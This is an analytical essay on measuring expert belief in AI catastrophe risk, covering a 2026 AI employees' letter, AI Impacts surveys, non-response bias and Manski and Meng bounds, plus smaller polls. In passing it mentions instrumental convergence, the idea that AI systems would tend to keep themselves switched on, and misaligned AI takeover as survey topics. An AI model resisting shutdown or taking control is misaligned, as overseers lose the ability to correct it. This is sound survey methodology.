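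None of these comments contradicts the request itself. Moshe Vardi signed the 2023 pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, but nobody among the 70 seems to have done the same here. The nearest case is Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his signature a "conflicted endorsement" because he didn't trust governments with powerful technology, but still thought they needed to understand what was coming. The comments are a good reason to treat the shares in the table as lower limits on support for preparing the tools, though not on support for a slowdown, which Hadfield didn't think necessary yet.

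The 70 signers who commented were also self-selected, and they were only 6% of all signers. Employees with unusual or strong opinions may have been the most eager to comment. Those with doubts may also have wanted to explain them, as Sawyer did.

### Mowshowitz's case for alarm

Mowshowitz called the letter the most important of its kind in years. In his view, it shows "unmistakably" that many employees of the major companies expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. He told readers to believe this even if they rejected the letter's request.

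But he also praised the wording for letting people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". The organizers had avoided words like "pause" and had not spelled out the threat to human survival. He thought the phrase about buying time to "address emerging risks" was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and he approved of the ambiguity. He thought the case for preparation was so strong that even people who doubted the more alarming claims should sign.

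If Mowshowitz is right about the wording, terrified employees and merely prudent ones could both sign easily, so a signature is weak evidence that an employee is terrified. For example, if a fifth of the employees who support the request were terrified, and they signed at a rate of 12%, compared with 8% for the other supporters, only 27% of signers would be terrified. A signature also doesn't fully establish that an employee has the expectation he attributes to them. The letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A signer might doubt this and still want the government to prepare for the possibility.

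The organizers' approach attracted people who disliked stronger statements. Dean Ball, who had objected to the October 2025 statement, was working at OpenAI by July 2026 and signed the letter. He wrote that he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow development, but that having no plan would be negligent. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, called the letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

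Some of the comments support Mowshowitz. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "personally quite scared" by the pace of progress. An anonymous colleague was terrified by how unprepared society was, and described a debate inside the companies about whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or four. But Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely and that the risk of catastrophe was still high enough to take seriously. David Krueger, who had proposed the 2023 extinction statement, guessed in Nolan's article that many signers had "a general sense of uneasiness". That seems a safer description of the typical signer than "terrified".

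Vague wording can also understate how alarmed signers are. Nate Soares, whose critique Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that sometimes break into other companies' computers, while signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. If Soares is right, some signers believe something much more frightening than what they signed, and Mowshowitz may be right about them. But the evidence for that would have to come from their comments or private conversations, because the letter had to be acceptable to people who weren't frightened.

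His other conclusion is easier to defend. He wrote that the letter raised his hopes partly because it proved such a text could get this much support. The day after the extinction statement launched in 2023, its list of signatories included no Meta employees. In 2026, the chief scientist of Meta AI and at least 61 colleagues signed a letter about losing control of AI. Senior people at competing companies were willing to discuss a coordinated slowdown in public, whatever share of their staff agreed with them.

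The list doesn't show how strongly any signatory felt. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed by name in July, as Hadfield did. Fortune reported that Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

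## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

A signature on the employees' letter shows that someone wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has asked published AI researchers for that probability four times. It received answers from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Readers can compare the rounds because the questions have hardly changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

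### How AI Impacts finds and questions researchers

For its first two surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. It wrote to everyone who had published in any of the six in the previous year and whose address it could find. About 15% of these roughly 20,000 people took part. One paper was enough to be invited, so the target population includes graduate students as well as famous professors. It leaves out researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

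Grace described the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Staff announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered participants $50. They had also tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood each one.

To cover more topics without making the survey longer, AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents. Only a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within a hundred years because the rest received a different version, but some readers concluded that the rest had skipped it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

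### Four questions about the worst outcomes

In 2023, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What AI Impacts asked in 2023 | Who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | About half (1,321 people) | 5% |
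| How likely is this within the next hundred years? | About a quarter | 5% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause it? | About a quarter | 10% |
| How likely is the overall effect of such AI to be extremely bad, for example human extinction? | Nearly everyone | 5% |

Across the four questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was highest for the question about control, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain this. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

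*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%, their median would be 5%, their mean would be 16.2%, and four of the ten would have given at least 10%. A journalist could truthfully summarize the same answers in a calm or an alarming way by choosing among these figures.

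Headlines in January 2024 mostly used the median. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim leaves out "disempowerment". A respondent who expects people to survive but permanently lose any say over their future could give a high number without expecting anyone to die. The claim also suggests that researchers agree on 5%, when their answers range widely on both sides of it.

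Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% put at least a 5% chance on an extremely good one. A statement warning of extinction and a statement celebrating AI could both have collected signatures from a large share of the respondents.

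The answers about timing are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure. In 2023, respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the seemingly similar milestone of automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much. Answers also depended on the form of the question. People who gave the chance of the first milestone by certain years implied that it was 34 years away, while people who gave years for certain probabilities implied 17. Answers to the extinction questions were more consistent, but a respondent who answered 5% might well have answered 2% or 10% if AI Impacts had asked a little differently.

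### The answers from December 2024

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the median answer to the general extinction question has since risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. For all three extinction questions combined, the mean answer among 1,489 respondents was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

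A small change of opinion could have doubled the median in 14 months, because people usually answer with round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 49% of respondents give 10% or more, the median will probably be 5%, and if 51% do, it will be 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

The response rate also fell, to 10% (2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which cut the replies by 23% to 1,580. Grace's FAQ had criticized a rival survey for apparently excluding a similar share, 20%, of its completed responses. Removing people outside the target population is reasonable, but the size of the cut suggests that thousands of people in the sampling frame shouldn't have been there.

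AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less than they used to at the six venues. The survey is therefore likely to miss people like the employees who signed the July 2026 letter. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

Respondents disagreed on what to do. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than at present, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%. Although about half the respondents see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, respondents overall were evenly split on slowing down, so the extinction figures would give a badly wrong estimate of support for the pause letter.

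### Who might have stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, which runs one of the five conferences, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions were slanted toward the view that AI is an existential danger. If many skeptics did the same, the results overstate how worried the field is. This is called non-response bias, an error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't.

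AI Impacts replies that most people could not have refused for this reason, since they didn't know the survey would mention extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. If the subject put people off, many should have quit when they reached it, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

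*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an idea of how people may answer when they do know the subject. It reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the general question before the event began. The wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced since 2023. But the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap between 50.5% and 16.2%.

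Recipients had some clues to the survey's subject despite the vague invitation. It linked to earlier surveys, some researchers recognized AI Impacts or its connections with people who work on AI safety, and Dietterich evidently knew what sort of questions to expect. Grace accepts that a few people don't respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of nonrespondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. Even 10% would not change the results much. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If a tenth of nonrespondents are skeptics who would all put it lower, and the rest think like the respondents, the share among everyone invited would be just under 37%.

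Respondents especially interested in AI safety could also distort the results. A few people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. To gauge the possible effect, AI Impacts looked at how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". If all of them had put the risk at 10% or more, excluding them would reduce a 40% share of respondents giving such estimates to 33%. Respondents who had thought about the matter only a little or very little gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

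The 10.3% also supports a different objection, that hardly any of the respondents study the risk they are estimating. The two objections limit each other, because enthusiasts can't account for most of the answers if they are a small share of the respondents. Lack of study matters much more if one wants to know whether AI researchers are right than if one only wants to know what they believe. A researcher who has discussed the subject casually a few times and answers "5%" may mean only that it isn't impossible. Respondents to the Rethink Priorities poll of the American public may have done the same.

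AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not replied and compared them with those who had. Most groups responded at similar rates, according to the peer-reviewed version of the article by Grace and colleagues, but women replied at about 66% of the overall rate. Their answers also tended to be less extreme in both directions. Because women made up only about a tenth of the population, their lower response rate could have had little effect on the results. Even if the share of women who put the risk at 10% or more were 20 points lower than the share of men, the shortage of women would raise the overall share by less than one point. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, and those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would make researchers look more worried.

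None of this measures the opinions of people who didn't reply. Among men with German degrees, for example, skeptics may be less likely to reply than those who are worried, and comparing the numbers of men and of German graduates would not show that difference.

AI Impacts cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A rate of 15% is therefore normal for a survey of this size, but that isn't reassuring if such surveys are often wrong. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' own summary of the results, one commenter calculated that the payments must have cost about $138,000 and thought it might have been better to invite a random 4,000 researchers and offer them perhaps $100 each. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, asked how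 large the commenter thought the bias might be.

### Assuming nothing about the silent

The economist Charles Manski is known for a way of answering such questions without any assumption about the people who didn't reply. Let f be the share of invited people who reply, q the share of those replies that give at least 10%, and u the unknown share among the silent. The true share is

p = f × q + (1 − f) × u

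We don't know u, but it must be between 0 and 1. So p is at least f × q, if no nonrespondents would give at least 10%, and at most f × q + (1 − f), if all of them would. If 15% reply and 40% of those give at least 10%, p is between 6% (0.15 × 0.4) and 91% (6% plus the 85% who didn't reply).

The distance between the limits always equals the share of invited people who did not reply, so inviting ten times as many would not narrow it unless a larger share replied. In the December 2024 survey, 10% replied and 51% of them gave an answer of at least 10%, so the limits are about 5% and 95%.

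The same method works for a list of signatures. If 100 of 20,000 researchers sign sincerely, f is 0.005 and q is 1, so the limits are 0.5% and 100%.

On these terms, the survey is not much better than the list. It rules out shares below 6% or above 91%, while the list rules out only shares below 0.5%. The survey's lower limit is still useful because it reflects about 1,100 researchers who gave at least a 10% chance in confidential answers to a survey that nobody had advertised as a warning. The survey has an upper limit only because other respondents gave lower numbers.

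But researchers would have to behave very strangely for the true share to reach either limit. For it to be 6%, every researcher who would give at least 10% must have replied, while fewer than one in ten of the others did. It is more useful to calculate the true share by assuming that researchers who would give at least 10% were a certain number of times as likely to reply as the others. Dividing the odds among the replies by that number gives the odds in the whole field.

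| How likely researchers who give at least 10% are to reply, compared with the others | True share, if 40% of replies give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| One third as likely | 67% |
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

A ratio of three seems implausible because the invitation was vague and people who had hardly thought about the subject still answered. It is therefore hard to believe that only a few percent of the field sees a serious risk.

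The claim that the median is at least 5% is less secure than AI Impacts suggests. On the broader question about long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If the true share were exactly half, reply rates of 17.3% among those who give at least 5% and 12.7% among the rest would be enough to produce this result. Differences of that size are common, as the figures for women show. The median was the same among respondents who had given the subject little thought, which makes such a difference less likely here but doesn't rule it out, because people can dismiss the subject without having thought about it. Even a true median of 3% would reassure almost no one, and the number of researchers giving 10% or more would still be large.

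### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has shown how a very small tendency for one side to reply more often can spoil a large survey. He splits the error in a survey's result into three parts:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

As before, f is the share who reply. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation, across everyone invited, between replying and holding the opinion in question. It is zero if the two are unrelated. The standard deviation of opinion in the group, σ (sigma), measures how divided the group is. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly split.

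With f at 0.15, the square root is about 2.4. If ρ is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, the error is 0.05 × 2.4 × 0.5, or about 6 percentage points. In an evenly split field, a correlation this small means that 16.8% of the people who hold the view reply, compared with 13.2% of those who don't, so 56% of respondents hold the view instead of 50%.

When everyone in a random sample replies, the only error comes from chance and is typically σ divided by the square root of the sample size. That error would be 6 points for a sample of about 70 people. On this assumption, 2,778 replies are therefore about as informative as a random sample of 70 researchers who all replied. The usual margin of error, about 2 points for 2,778 replies, doesn't reflect this because it includes only chance error.

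| Correlation (ρ) | Reply rate of people who hold the view | Reply rate of the others | Error in percentage points | Random sample of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 14.6% | 1.2 | about 1,800 |
| 0.02 | 15.7% | 14.3% | 2.4 | about 440 |
| 0.05 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 6.0 | about 70 |
| 0.10 | 18.6% | 11.4% | 11.9 | about 18 |

Nobody has measured ρ for the AI Impacts surveys, and it could be negative, in which case the surveys understate how worried the field is. The main finding holds even with the 12-point error in the last row, which would reduce a share of 40% to 28%, still more than a quarter of the field.

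The formula also helps in judging the commenter's proposal. If the offer of $100 persuaded 40% of a random 4,000 researchers to reply, and the correlation were still 0.05, the error would fall to about 3 points. The 1,600 replies would be as informative as a random sample of about 270, which is nearly four times the equivalent figure for the 2,778 replies. The worst-case limits would also narrow, to 16% and 76% if 40% of the replies gave at least 10%. The payments would total $160,000, somewhat more than AI Impacts spent. The offer might not persuade that many people, but a higher payment should appeal most to researchers who don't care about the subject, which would probably lower ρ too.

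By the same arithmetic, the fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% makes the December 2024 results less reliable. A correlation of 0.05 would produce an error of 7.5 points instead of 6. However, if the same kinds of people reply in each round, most of the error cancels in comparisons between rounds. The survey is probably better evidence of a small rise in concern between 2023 and 2024 than of exactly how many researchers are concerned.

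### Why the formula doesn't work for a list of names

Meng's formula doesn't work for a list of signatures, such as 100 from a field of 20,000. The formula describes the difference between the recorded share and the true share, and the recorded share on a list of signatures is always 100%.

The equation still holds arithmetically, but it can't be used to correct the result. With f at 0.005, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that about 67% of the field agrees with the statement, and a correlation of 0.10 would mean about 33%. Choosing between those correlations requires knowing how much more willing supporters were to sign than everyone else, but people who disagreed could not sign at all, so ρ depends on the share being estimated. In a survey, researchers can at least check whether eager and indifferent respondents hold different opinions, as AI Impacts did. That check can't be done with a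 statement, because everyone who signs gives the same answer.

The calculation would have been possible if the form had included a second box for people who disagreed. If 100 of the 20,000 had ticked "agree" and 150 had ticked "disagree", the recorded share who agreed would be 40%, and we could use an estimate of ρ to estimate the error. But with only 250 people answering, even a ρ of 0.05 would mean an error of 22 percentage points.

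## How the choice of respondents changes survey answers

AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at certain venues, regardless of their views on AI risk. Other surveys have questioned people who came to a public talk, accepted an invitation to a summit or volunteered as experts. Typical answers range from 2% to about 50%, partly because the groups differ and partly because the questions do.

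In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In February, the organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions that a standing panel of experts made in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk. The oldest survey in the table, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), covers four groups surveyed in 2012 and 2013.

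| Group | How people entered | Answers | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI Impacts invited authors at six venues | 1,321 | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience of the Harvard talk, 2026 | They chose to attend | 89 | The same, if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
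| Summit attendees, 2026 | Organizers invited them | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The Institute sought out prominent people | From a panel of 339 | An AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
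| Specialists in AI risk, 2025 | Researchers invited them, colleagues nominated them or they volunteered | 120 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–13 | They had attended a conference, belonged to an association or were much cited | 170 | Existential catastrophe in the long run, if machines can do most jobs | Mean 18% |

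### Comparing the questions

The Institute's two figures come from the same panel of 339 experts, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as people policymakers would be likely to consult. The median was 2% assuming that AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% assuming that it would by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Changing the assumption therefore raised the median fivefold with the same respondents.

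Changing the event in the question made an even larger difference. The panel's median probability was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by the same year, the median was 5%, even assuming rapid progress.

The 10% figure is also not the panel's overall forecast, because most members did not expect rapid progress. In an earlier round, according to Murphy and colleagues, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario. Suppose an expert with these expectations puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% in the rapid scenario, 2% in the slow one and 5% in the moderate one. Her overall estimate is then about 5%, half the 10% that a headline would probably report.

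The Harvard and AI Impacts rows can be roughly compared because Kestin and Soares borrowed the AI Impacts wording. They added the condition that companies proceed unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. They also had respondents choose a range instead of writing in a number, and used the middle of each range to calculate the mean. Someone who would have written 5% for AI Impacts had to choose "5–20%" at Harvard, and was counted as 12.5%. Even so, most of the 34-point gap is probably due to differences in who answered the surveys.

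The Summit's 25% can't be compared with the Institute's 10%, because AI could take control from people permanently without killing a tenth of them, and a disaster could kill a tenth and leave the survivors in charge. The Summit's question also didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology such as nuclear war. The 21.5% from the specialists in AI risk shouldn't be compared with any other row, because a large enough financial loss would count as a catastrophe in that survey even if nobody died.

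### Four groups, one question

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows more clearly how much the choice of respondents matters, because all four of its groups answered the same question within about six months. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe".

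| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

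Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, though they also say that the vast majority of people at the 2012 conferences, who gave the highest figure, did technical work. The way the groups were chosen could explain the difference at least as well. The two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted, while the other two came from a membership list and a citation ranking. People who travel to a conference on machines with general intelligence presumably take the prospect more seriously than the average member of a professional association.

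Many people at the 2011 conference were critical of claims that AI would progress easily, so enthusiasm for the technology can't be the whole explanation. Their doubts about whether such machines would ever exist did not affect this answer, because they had to assume for the question that the machines would exist.

The mean of 18% for all respondents depends heavily on who replied. The conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 answers, although they made up only 36% of the people invited. Weighting each group by the number invited reduces the mean to about 12%. The weighted mean still isn't an estimate for AI researchers in general, because nearly half the weight goes to one country's association, and only one in ten of its members replied.

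AI experts don't always give the highest estimates of AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median answer was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the general public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and they were not required to know much about AI.

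### Pressing people who had not replied

Müller and Bostrom suspected that people who thought humanlike machines were unlikely, or that the whole idea was confused, would ignore their questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He added that discussing imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures.

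To find out whether other non-respondents agreed with him, they picked 11 at random from the 2011 conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed these 28 people by personal email, explaining that an answer would help in understanding the bias. One of the 11 and two of the 17 replied.

This method can work very well if most of the people in the random sample eventually answer. If all 17 of the much-cited authors had answered, with a mean of 4% for existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the 29 who had replied without pressure, the 17 would have represented the 71 authors who had not replied. The estimate for all 100 would then have been about 5%. With only 17 answers there would still have been some chance error, but researchers would no longer have had to assume what those 71 authors thought.

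Two answers are too few to show whether the silent authors had different opinions from those who responded. Both of the cited authors who eventually answered expected humanlike machines earlier than the median of their group. If the silent authors had the same opinions as the others, two picked at random would both be on the early side 25% of the time. If 70% of the silent authors expected later dates, this would still happen 9% of the time. The likelihood ratio is less than 3, and even that assumes the two were typical of the 17, although they were the only ones a personal email could persuade.

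Müller and Bostrom also compared only the expected dates, not the answers about catastrophe, and someone can expect such machines soon but consider them harmless. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment, and said only that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. The attempt did show how firmly people had decided not to answer, since 25 ignored even a personal appeal. They may have been busy, but anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion was probably among them.

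### Whom to count as an expert

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows how the mix of experts can determine the result. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers, about 10%. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he was taking part in. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

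Field asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. One statement was that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The mean rating was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. For the whole sample it was 3.13, slightly above the neutral midpoint. If Field had recruited only safety researchers and academics, in equal numbers, the mean would have been 2.42, and he could have reported that experts reject the claim.

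His results also show the risk of using one statement to represent a group's views. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. They may have thought that the risks were overstated but still deserved researchers' attention.

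Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well, though Field's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

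Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The ten or so safety researchers, who know these terms from their jobs and were by far the most worried, could also have produced much of the correlation by themselves. Calculating the correlation for the academics alone would test this.

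Saeri and colleagues required every participant to have expertise in AI risk, which meant at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. After each round, the organizers show panelists the others' answers and reasons, without names, and let them revise their own answers. Revising helps people who misread a question, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous panelist to sway the rest. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

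Saeri and colleagues recruited experts by emailing people in their own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching others through professional networks and posting a form on which anyone could propose themselves. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents came through the last two channels, where the number of people reached is unknown, as it is for an open letter that people sign on a website. They warn that experts who put themselves forward may be more concerned than other experts.

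The participants then selected themselves again, because of the 24 risks, they estimated the severity of only those on which they claimed expertise. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities comes from the 120 who said they knew that subject. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination who thought talk of dangerous capabilities was hype would probably not have been among them.

Repeated rounds also make the answers less independent, because by November participants had twice seen what the others thought. The first-round answers are therefore better evidence of what experts think on their own, though the last-round answers better reflect what they think after hearing one another's reasons. Even after this feedback, participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and when all 272 could name up to three top concerns, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

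### Asking people who came because they care

The Harvard audience resembles the signers of a public statement more than a sample of any profession. The organizers advertised a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about 180 people came. Only eight of the 89 whose answers Kestin and Soares analyzed were faculty or academic researchers. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed with the sentence in the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The two years between the surveys may explain some of this difference, but the audience's interest in the subject probably explains more.

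Before the talk, 57% of the 89 respondents put the risk at 40% or higher. If people with such high estimates were ten times as likely to attend as others who saw the announcement, people with high estimates would make up only about 12% of everyone who saw it. Nobody knows the real ratio, and nobody can work it out from the attendees' answers alone.

Self-selection may also have hidden the pattern that Field found. Prior reading about AI risk had no significant correlation with the audience's estimates before the talk. This could be because people who knew little about the subject and weren't worried didn't attend, so the newcomers who came were already about as worried as those who had read about it.

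The Summit's organizers chose whom to invite, and they acknowledge that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves attention. One critic objected online that the guests had been selected partly for sharing a set of ideas, and had received memos by leading proponents of those ideas before being polled. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The results also cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to let the organizers share their answers.

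Both questionnaires recorded information that a list of names would have omitted. The Summit estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. When asked where people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort, respondents leaned slightly toward less effort on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI and strongly toward more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. An outsider who saw only the guest list would probably have guessed wrong about the answer on misaligned AI.

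In the Harvard poll, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Before the talk, about 83 of the 89 could have sincerely signed the extinction statement, but their signatures would not have shown that 38 people in the room put the risk below 40%.
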